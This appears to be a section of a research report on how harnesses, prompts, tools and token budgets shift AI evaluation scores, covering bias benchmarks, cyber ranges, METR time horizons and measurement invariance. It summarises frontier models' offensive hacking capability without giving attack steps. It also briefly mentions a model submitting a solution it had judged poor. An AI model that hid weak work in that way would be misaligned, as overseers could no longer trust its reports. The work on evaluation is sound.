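A harness can also change a score by changing the question the model sees. Gringras (2026) tested this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts). Six models answered the questions directly and in three harnesses. The October 2026 revision reports 60,112 scored responses, down from 62,808 in an earlier version.

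Two of the harnesses, ReAct and a multi-agent design, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point margin Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. The remaining harness, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It divided each question among several copies of the model and combined their answers.

A small detail of the prompt seems to explain much of the change in scores. When map-reduce divided up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered an open-ended question and the last step had to convert their answers back into a choice.

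A separate experiment asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Removing the answer options raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. These differences reflect the scoring method as well as the format, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones.

These benchmarks measure safety behaviour, not capability. Flattering users less doesn't make a model better or worse at breaking into a server, so the small average effect of two harnesses here doesn't show that harnesses have little effect on hacking tests. The format experiment included one capability test, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Removing the answer options lowered MMLU scores by 9.2 points, which is unsurprising because options give the model something to recognise or rule out.

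The effect also varied widely between models. In map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions became 16.8 points worse, while Llama 4's became 18.8 points better. An average effect near zero can mean that the harness has no effect, or that it helps some models and hurts others.

Prompts caused other problems on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One web-research test told models to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, while the harness told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. This conflict led some models to write an explanation in the answer field, which the grader marked wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also withdrew all results from an airline harness after they found that its prompt contained examples from the test, which can raise scores by giving away answers.

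### Changing only the tools

Few published comparisons change only the tools, and the most direct ones come from companies with products to promote. Zhang and colleagues cite two. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reported that an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after it cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder software test, adding a helper agent that searches code raised several models' scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. The first result suggests that too many tools can reduce an agent's performance, but neither result is strong evidence without independent replication.

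It is difficult to design an experiment that isolates the effect of the harness, prompt or tools. *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out that changing the available tools also changes the tool descriptions in the prompt and how the harness handles requests and returns results. If an evaluator adds a debugger, for instance, the model gets a new ability, a longer prompt and new kinds of error message at once. To separate these effects, the evaluator could describe the debugger in the prompt but disable it, or compare two debuggers with the same functions but different commands.

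A single detail of a tool can affect whether a run finishes. For *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models in four harnesses on three sets of computer tasks. In one harness, PI, the command line has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. Records of individual runs show that this happened on the final command of 34 runs. GPT-6 Astra did well in PI, where it set its own time limits on most commands.

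OpenHands had a different weakness. It stops a run when the model repeats the same failed action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 repeatedly tried to edit a file without supplying the new text. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but was stopped before it wrote any code, while the same design passed in two other harnesses. Kimi's faulty requests contributed to these failures, but it performed better in a harness that helped it recover.

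### Which differences are larger than chance?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

Scores are noisier on smaller tests than on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On the leaderboard's 50-task version, the same randomness would give a standard deviation of about 5 points for each score and 7 for the difference between two scores. A gap of 5 points could therefore easily be chance. Swings of 34 and 48 points are far too large for this randomness to explain, even though the leaderboard usually has only one run per combination.

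Suppose that a model solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ in one harness and *q*ᵢ in another, and that an evaluator runs each of *n* tasks *r* times in each harness. If the runs are independent, the variance of the measured gap is approximately:

Var(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)/*n* + mean[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)]/(*nr*)

The left-hand term reflects the choice of tasks, because another sample might have suited one of the harnesses better, and the right-hand term is run-to-run noise. Repeating the runs reduces only the right-hand term, so an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond a small set of tasks also needs more tasks.

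Several of the results look weaker once noise is taken into account. Vats and Golev's largest gap, 8 points for MiniMax, has a 95% interval from 0 to 18. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness changed GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but that was 4 tasks out of 15. Noise from a single trial was about 13 points, so the paper reports the result as an estimate and does not test its significance.

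Reporting the gap between the best and worst of several harnesses also exaggerates the effect. This gap can never be negative, so chance alone will make it positive. Starace reports a gap of 5.8 points for GPT-5.5 on GAIA Level 2, with an interval from 1.9 to 13.2. That interval excludes zero, but the interval for the difference between each of the three pairs of harnesses includes it.

More tasks and repeated runs make smaller effects detectable. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared harnesses associated with particular model families against UK AISI's Inspect on 570 cases, with three runs each. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its own family's harness than in Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own. The intervals for both differences exclude zero. The differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

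A model can get similar total scores in two harnesses while solving different tasks in each. If a case counts as solved when at least two of three runs succeed, Qwen solved 75 cases only in its own harness and 59 only in Inspect. Some of these differences would have arisen by chance even with the same harness. But if others are caused by the harness, an evaluator who uses only one may miss specific things the model can do, even when the overall score looks right.

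Repeated runs do not correct grading errors. If a harness always ends conversations in a way that prevents grading, every repetition will contain the same error, and the low score will look reliable. Evaluators have to find such errors by reading records of the runs or checking the final state of the environment.

### Does the order of models stay the same?

If every model gained about the same from a better harness, scores would rise but rankings would not change. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides the main evidence that rankings are stable. Ndzomga examined whether a smaller set of tasks can predict how agents would do on a full test, using eight tests, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations.

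In one analysis, Ndzomga chose tasks using data from all but one harness, then used those tasks to predict the results of agents in the harness left out. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. Predictions of the scores themselves were worse, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time instead of a whole harness.

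This is good evidence that a few well-chosen tasks can stand in for a long test. But the analysis ranks combinations of a model and a harness, and doesn't check whether a fixed set of models keeps the same order when the harness changes. The data could not fully support that comparison, since seven of the eight tests had only two harnesses each, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that the leaderboard behind those seven does not pair every model with every harness. Agents are also easier to rank when they range from very weak to very strong than when several leading models are close together.

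Ndzomga argues that rankings are less vulnerable than scores because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order intact. This is true if a harness affects all the models alike, but in Li and colleagues' experiment it affected them differently. The table shows how two leading models did on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
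|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Claude led Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 in PI. With one scored run per task, the 8-point lead is less than one standard error, so Astra might be as good as Claude in OpenHands. The 38-point change in the gap is about three standard errors if the four scores are independent. Even though this is the most striking of several comparisons, it suggests that the two models respond very differently to these harnesses.

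On a web-navigation test, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in another. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 52,168 runs across six tests and found that the best harness varied with both the model and the test. Some apparent reversals in ranking are probably noise, though. The three models in the 100-task SWE-bench experiment changed places in six of nine comparisons, but their scores were so close that a few tasks could have decided the order.

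So rankings seem fairly stable across a wide range of agents but much less stable among the best models. Even a perfectly stable ranking would not show whether a model has reached a threshold. In Starace's primary Level 2 results, the five models rank in the same order in ReAct and planner-actor-rater, but if 60% were an indicative threshold, two models would be above it in ReAct and four in planner-actor-rater.

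A ranking can help when evaluators already know whether another model has reached the threshold. A new model that is more capable than one that has reached it has probably reached it too, and a new model that is less capable than one known to be below it is probably also below. But a new frontier model often outranks every earlier model. If all of those were below the threshold, the new model could be slightly more capable than they are or far past the threshold, and evaluators can't tell which from its rank. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests when "absolute capability claims are needed", and saying that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold is such a claim.

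## How much do results change on tests of dangerous capabilities?

Even with the same model, scores on hacking tests can change as much as scores on ordinary agent tasks. The best evidence is for the token budget. With 20 times as many tokens, leading models could complete hacking tasks that were about seven times as long. The evidence about harnesses is more mixed. OpenAI found that one model did better at hacking when its harness compacted the context, while METR found no clear difference between its own general harnesses and two commercial ones on tests of autonomy.

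### Token budgets in hacking tests

UK AISI's tests of hacking ability include short exercises and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through machine by machine. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps and ends when the model takes data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a setup with a ReAct-style harness, standard security tools, five independent runs, budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and compaction to keep long runs going.

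Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models on this range and on a shorter one that simulates an industrial control system. They varied the budget and found that performance rose roughly in line with its logarithm:

*S*(*b*) ≈ *a* + *c* log₁₀ *b*

Here *S* is performance, *b* is the budget in tokens, and *a* and *c* are constants for a given model. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about *c* to performance, and Folkerts and colleagues saw no plateau.

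OpenAI summarises the result as an improvement of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, but doesn't specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. It is almost certainly relative. A relative gain of 59% would take a model from an average of 10 of the 32 steps to about 16. A gain of 59 percentage points would take it to about 29, which is hard to reconcile with no model finishing the range until April 2026, after these tests.

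Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the scores at that budget are only lower bounds on the scores at larger budgets. A run that succeeds within 10 million tokens has also succeeded within 100 million, so the share of successful runs can rise or stay level as the token limit increases, but it can't fall. If that share has been flat for a long stretch before the limit, more tokens would probably add little in that harness. If it is still rising at the limit, some of the runs recorded as failures would probably have succeeded with more tokens. The results up to the limit can't show how many, because the share might level off just past it or keep climbing.

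UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to several other tests. Models solved about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million and counted only complete attacks would have scored every model zero on it.

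A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, UK AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to succeed. The tokens grew roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied widely around this trend, but on average a tight budget leaves enough tokens for short tasks and too few for long ones, which are often the closest to a real attack.

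The institute measures each model's hacking ability by its 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. The leading models' horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set an indicative threshold at 8 hours, the same models would have been well below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

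The models probably failed long tasks partly for reasons that more tokens don't fix. If the token budget had been the only limit, and the tokens needed grew in proportion to task length, a budget 20 times as large should have allowed tasks about 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A low token budget therefore understates the abilities of the newest models the most, and those are usually the ones whose threshold status is in doubt. It also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three, a large difference for a developer trying to predict when its models will reach a threshold. Despite the average improvement, newer models did worse than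 their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

UK AISI set its 2.5-million-token limit because success rates on the short tasks were otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple harness "artificially" lower success rates, but accepts this to get a measure that it can compare across models. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but it makes the measure a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do, particularly since AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets in hacking tests.

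Attackers can also raise a token budget more easily than they can improve a harness. If the harness already supports long runs, extending a run takes more money but no engineering skill. To match a particular adversary, an evaluator therefore needs to estimate how much that adversary would spend as well as what software they could build.

### Why compaction affects the budget

More tokens help only if the harness lets the model use them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges when the harness compacted the context as the run grew longer. It concluded that testing certain models without compaction would understate what they can do.

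Without compaction, a run can fill its context window and stop long before it uses up its token budget. A model might then score the same with 10 million tokens as with 100 million, and an evaluator could mistake this plateau for the limit of the model's ability. UK AISI's long runs on The Last Ones used compaction, so the steady gains that Folkerts and colleagues saw came from models in a harness that could use a large budget.

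OpenAI's finding is direct evidence that a harness feature can affect results on a test relevant to a threshold. But the finding concerns one model on OpenAI's own ranges, and OpenAI expects the effect only in some models.

### The hardest range so far

UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute planted a weak route in earlier ranges, but in this one the models had to find their own. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers modelled the likely threats and put the design through a security review. Three OpenAI models attempted the range without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The times and costs in the table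 come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

(An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

Luck can't explain much of this. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Earlier results on ranges were less decisive. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but chance could easily produce that difference.

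The conditions of the test matter more than the sampling error. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results apply to someone who has bypassed them or has permission to work without them. They don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. This suits judgements about capability thresholds, which have to set safeguards aside. Testing without safeguards would also become more realistic if open-weight models gained the same abilities, since users can remove those models' safeguards. Chen Xiyu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, citing UK AISI, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the leading models.

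The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders. The test therefore did not show whether either Astra model could have avoided detection, kept its access or done damage on a live network. A median run of 15 or 43 hours would have given a security team some time to notice. In separate tests, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from Sol's 85%, but was almost no better at evading detection, with average success of 52% against Sol's 51%. The big improvement on Zero Energy may therefore not predict well how the models would fare against active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include such defenders for similar reasons.

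A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute considers the models to have effectively started as an attacker with a foothold would, though they had no login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a defended network from inside, and weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. These runs can't show how much the error helped. If Sol had the same access, its failures show that the access was not enough by itself. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

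This error matters for the Critical rating that OpenAI had given both Astra models. UK AISI thinks its results support that rating, because the models planned and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. But an attack that starts with unintended inside access is not quite end to end. Evaluators also use "hardened" differently, since GPT-6 Astra had no success against the targets that Irregular classed as fully hardened.

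Other conditions could have made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would normally have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to get through but also fewer ways in. UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

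### METR's time horizon

Some evaluators test autonomy more generally, meaning how much work a model can do without human help. METR measures this with a time horizon like the one UK AISI uses for hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can do work that would take an expert eight hours, though the agent may finish much sooner.

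METR first times human experts on a set of tasks, most of them involving software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. For a task that takes a person time *t*, one way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

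When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The constant *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 2^(−1.39/*β*), which is always shorter. If *β* were 0.7, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines the agent being tested as a model together with a harness. But it plots each agent's horizon against the model's release date, and people often quote these horizons as properties of the model alone.

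Most of METR's measurements use one of two general harnesses, a simple ReAct loop or Triframe. In Triframe, an adviser first suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action. This uses more computation per step but gives the model a chance to reject a bad idea before acting on it.

Using the same few harnesses makes models easier to compare, provided the rest of the setup also stays the same. METR later enlarged its set of tasks and moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect. It announced the change and tested models again under the new setup, so that new and old models could be compared on the same software. The original estimates remain available as a separate series. Because the tasks and the software changed together, comparing the two series doesn't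 isolate the effect of the software.

### Do commercial harnesses do better?

METR's general harnesses could still understate what models can do if specialised products work much better. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into optimising their coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

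METR found no statistically significant difference for either model. It estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the commercial harness may have been slightly worse. METR's earlier trials with other Claude and OpenAI models also showed no major improvement from the commercial harnesses.

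These percentages show how often one harness beat the other, but not by how much. Each harness could win half the samples whether the uncertainty about the gap was small or large. The evidence supports METR's conclusion that the difference "probably isn't huge" better than it supports a claim that the harnesses are equivalent.

Technical problems could have hidden a benefit from the commercial harnesses. METR's scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. METR also considered its versions of the commercial harnesses "rough around the edges" and thought that prompting the model not to give up early might moderately improve their results. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version made for coding, but doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon. A doubling could still matter if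 a model is close to a cut-off.

The run records suggest why products that work well for programmers had no clear advantage here. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended with a short report offering further help, although no user was there to accept it. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan and submitted it anyway. A user could ask for another attempt, but in METR's tests the model works alone, so a harness designed around frequent human feedback may be at a disadvantage.

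METR also checked whether Opus 4.5 would do better in Claude Code with more tokens. The model had 8 million tokens in both harnesses, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. In UK AISI's hacking tests, by contrast, a larger budget made a great difference. One likely explanation is that 8 million tokens were already enough for most of the METR tasks that Opus could do, whereas UK AISI's 2.5 million were too few for many hacking tasks. The models and kinds of task also differed, so the two results don't conflict.

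The null result depends partly on which general harness METR chose for each model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR thus compared each commercial product with the general harness that seemed to suit its model better. If METR had used ReAct for both, GPT-5's baseline would probably have been lower, and Codex might have looked like an improvement.

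Both models are also several generations old as of late 2026. The null result may not hold for newer models, since Claude Opus 5 scored unevenly across Li and colleagues' four harnesses. METR expected to repeat the comparison as new models came out.

### Biology and AI research

Direct evidence about harness effects is harder to find for biology and AI research than for hacking. A clean experiment in biology would ask one model the same questions with and without tools such as literature search or DNA analysis software. OpenAI's paired scores for Astra on biology tests don't provide this comparison, because both scores in each pair come from the same runs and differ only in how refusals are counted.

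Developers do publish some results for different amounts of computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does on a problem, instead of giving a single score. Like UK AISI's budget curves, this lets a reader see whether performance was still improving at the highest setting. But more reasoning doesn't give a model a tool it lacks, so a flat curve wouldn't rule out gains from a better harness.

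Extra computation may help less in biology than in hacking. UK AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. Someone troubleshooting a laboratory protocol may have to wait days to learn whether a suggestion worked, and a model answering a written question about that protocol gets no feedback. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But larger budgets did improve scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, so extra computation can help on written tests too. It would probably help more on a biology test that lets the model write and run its own analyses.

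Evidence from coding is more relevant to AI research, since much of that work is writing programs and running experiments. OpenAI cites CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of published papers, as a case where switching the harness to Claude Code changed both performance and cost. METR's null result points the other way. Neither result establishes how much the harness matters for thresholds on AI self-improvement, because reproducing a paper or finishing a well-defined software task is a small part of what a research team does.

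These thresholds also depend on a company's internal tools, so an outside evaluator using a public harness could run every task correctly and still test a weaker system than the one the company uses internally.

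## What would it mean for a test to measure the same thing in every harness?

Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. A questionnaire on attitudes to immigration might give Germany a higher average than the United States because attitudes differ, or because the translated questions mean something slightly different. If the questionnaire has measurement invariance, the translation can't be the reason. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1992 definition by Horn and McArdle, under which a test is invariant if it measures the same attribute under "different conditions of observing and studying a phenomenon." This definition also suits harnesses because it isn't limited to comparisons between groups of people.

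The standard formal definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith (1993). Let *X* be the scores on a set of tasks, *θ* the latent ability that the scores are meant to reflect, and *h* the harness. The test is invariant across harnesses if

P(*X* | *θ*, *h*) = P(*X* | *θ*)

The equation means that once you know the ability, knowing which harness produced the scores doesn't help you predict them. It applies to the whole distribution of scores, so at a given ability, the harness must not affect the average, the spread or the chance of any particular result.

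An invariant test can give different average scores in two laboratories, and should if one tests stronger models than the other. Scores can also be equal when invariance fails. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2026) describes how this happens when researchers give language models human personality tests. Many of these tests score some questions in reverse, so a model that picks the same answer every time ends up near the middle of the scale, where human averages also tend to be. The match doesn't show whether the model has a personality. Similarly, a weak model in a good harness and a strong model in a poor one could both score 50% on a hacking test.

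### Four levels of invariance

Meredith's condition is demanding, so researchers usually check it in stages. Suppose an evaluator divides a hacking test into several groups of tasks. A common model for the score on group *j* in harness *h* is

*X*ⱼₕ = *ν*ⱼₕ + *λ*ⱼₕ*θ* + *ε*ⱼₕ

The intercept *ν* is the expected score of a model whose ability is zero on whatever scale the evaluator has chosen. The loading *λ* is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability. The residual *ε* is everything ability doesn't explain, including luck. Each level of invariance keeps the requirements of the level before it and adds one. The table gives each level's technical name, an example of how a harness could violate it, and the comparisons that Leitgöb and colleagues say it permits, adapted to AI models.

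| Level | What is the same in every harness | Example of a violation | What evaluators can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal form (configural) | Which tasks reflect the ability | Web access turns a hacking task into a search for a published solution | Nothing yet |
| Equal loadings (metric) | How much each score rises with ability | A small budget makes weak and strong models alike fail long tasks | How ability relates to other quantities, such as training compute |
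| Equal intercepts (scalar) | The expected score at a given ability | One harness counts garbled tool requests as failed steps | Average abilities of models tested in different harnesses |
| Equal residuals (strict) | The amount of unexplained variation | One harness has an unreliable network connection | The same averages, with equally precise scores |

The Last Ones is an extreme case of unequal loadings. With a budget of 10 million tokens, every model would have scored zero for complete attacks, so the loading would be zero.

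If the form and loadings are equal but the intercepts differ, evaluators can still compare trends across harnesses, such as how fast ability grows with training compute, because adding a constant to every score in one harness doesn't change the slope. But they can't tell whether a model tested in one harness is more capable than a model tested in another, because the constant might account for the whole difference in scores.

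An indicative threshold needs equal intercepts too. If a new harness raises every intercept, models will reach a 50% line at a lower level of ability than the developer intended.

Leitgöb and colleagues explain that most applied researchers don't check for equal residuals, because unequal residuals don't bias comparisons of group averages. But a threshold decision is usually about one model, so noise matters more. Suppose a model's expected score is 45% and the threshold is 50%. If the standard error is 3 points, the model has about a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold by luck. If a less reliable harness raises the standard error to 10 points without changing the expected score, the chance is about 31%.

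Survey data rarely satisfy even the first three levels, so researchers have developed weaker standards. Partial invariance may require only two questions to have equal loadings and intercepts in every group, although simulation studies disagree about when this is enough. Approximate invariance allows small differences between groups on every question, as long as they are centred on zero. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution when differences are large or systematic, because the method pulls the unusual values towards the average and distorts the normal ones. That warning applies to harnesses, which can change scores by tens of points and often change a whole class of tasks in the same direction.

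### When one task changes more than the others

A few tasks can be enough to stop a test from being invariant. In psychometrics, a question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Similarly, a task shows DIF across harnesses when its difficulty for models of equal ability depends on the harness.

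*A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* describes a common way to look for DIF, which is to fit a logistic regression to each question. For a task in two harnesses, with *h* equal to 0 in one and 1 in the other, the regression is

logit P(success) = *a* + *bθ* + *ch* + *d*(*θ* × *h*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It converts percentages from 0 to 100 into a scale with no limits. If *c* is nonzero and *d* is zero, the harness makes the task easier or harder by the same amount at every level of ability, which is uniform DIF. If *d* is nonzero, the size of the change depends on ability. A program that translates machine code into readable instructions might make one reverse-engineering task easier for every model. If only strong models can use its output, the DIF is nonuniform.

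Nobody can observe *θ*, so analysts usually substitute the total score. This is risky when the conditions are harnesses, because a better harness can raise the total. The analyst will then match a weaker model in the better harness with a stronger model in the plain one and treat them as equally able. As a result, the regression will find only the tasks that changed more or less than the rest and will miss a change that affects every task equally.

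Translated tests show how much DIF there can be when the same models take a test under different conditions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave about 100 language models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. After adjusting for some languages being harder for models overall, they found that, on average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems they tested and 31.8% of the knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. Across both tests, the average change in difficulty would shift a model's chance of answering a question correctly by about 22 percentage points if that chance started at 50%.

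All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. Translation also changes the question itself, while a change of harness often doesn't. But an evaluator would want the same design for comparing harnesses, and the result is a reason not to rely on averages. Qwen's totals were similar in two harnesses but came from partly different sets of solved cases, so they might hide the same kind of change.

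### Two models in two harnesses

A small example shows how a harness can affect a threshold decision. Suppose that every task in a test is equally hard and that a model's chance of success *p* on each task follows

logit *p* = *θ* + shift

where the shift depends on the harness and is zero in harness 1. Model A has an ability of −0.4 and model B has an ability of 0.4, so they score 40% and 60%. The developer has set an indicative threshold at 50%.

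Harness 2 is better. It might add 1.0 to every model's logit, or it might help A much more than B, adding 1.5 to A's logit and only 0.2 to B's.

| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2, equal shift | Harness 2, unequal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 65% |

With the equal shift, B stays ahead of A, so the choice of harness doesn't change which model looks more capable. But A is now above the 50% line. The gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 15 because there is less room for improvement near the top of a percentage scale, though it is still 0.8 on the logit scale.

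With unequal shifts, the order reverses. If the developer had tested only in harness 1, it would have looked more closely at B and might have released A without further safeguards. Anyone who then ran both models in harness 2 would find A the better hacker. No single correction to the 50% line could fix this, because A and B need different corrections.

In the unequal case, one number also can't describe a model's ability in both harnesses. We need at least one more for each model, to describe how well it works with harness 2. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) note in *Anchor Point Selection* that DIF can arise the same way in human tests, when some questions draw on a secondary ability that is distributed differently in the two groups. For instance, an arithmetic test with long written problems is partly a test of reading.

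Something close to the unequal case occurs in practice. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows involving several languages, ran the same models in four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored 78.5% and 78.1%. Changing the harness shifted Opus's score by about 1.6 on the logit scale and GLM's by about 0.02. Opus led by 14 points in Claude Code and trailed by 8 in Codex. On a test of 100 tasks, chance could explain an 8-point deficit, but it would very rarely produce a fall of 22 points.

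Reversals seem to be less common across public leaderboards as a whole. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed two coding-agent leaderboards with a logit model like the one above, plus a term for each pair of model and harness. If the shift is equal, these pair terms are all zero. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) had treated ability as the sum of a model part and a harness part, which assumes an equal shift. Bulut rejected this assumption on both leaderboards, but the departures from it were small. On one of them, SWE-bench Verified, some models had been run in the same two harnesses, which allowed 15 pairwise comparisons between models. The order reversed in two of these, both with small gaps.

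The 1.3 difference between A's gain and B's is fairly large by this standard. If the pair terms are independent and normally distributed, with the spread that Bulut estimated, a difference at least that large would occur in about one comparison in four on SWE-bench Verified and one in 28 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of that spread comes from noise between runs, or from differences in budget or version that the leaderboards don't record, so the true rate may be lower. But even one in 28 isn't negligible for evaluators comparing many models.

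### Is the gain bias or ability?

When both models gain 1.0 in harness 2, there are two ways to describe what happened. The test may have become easier, in which case the higher scores overstate the models' ability. Or each model may have become more capable in its new harness, in which case the scores are right. To see why the scores can't settle this, give each task *j* its own difficulty *b*ⱼ and write the shift as *s*:

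logit *p* = *θ* + *s* − *b*ⱼ

An analyst can add *s* to the model's ability, so that the system has ability *θ* + *s* and the tasks are as hard as before. Or the analyst can leave the ability at *θ* and subtract *s* from the difficulty of every task, which becomes *b*ⱼ − *s*. Both versions predict the same probability of success for every model on every task, so more tasks or more runs would not help the analyst choose between them.

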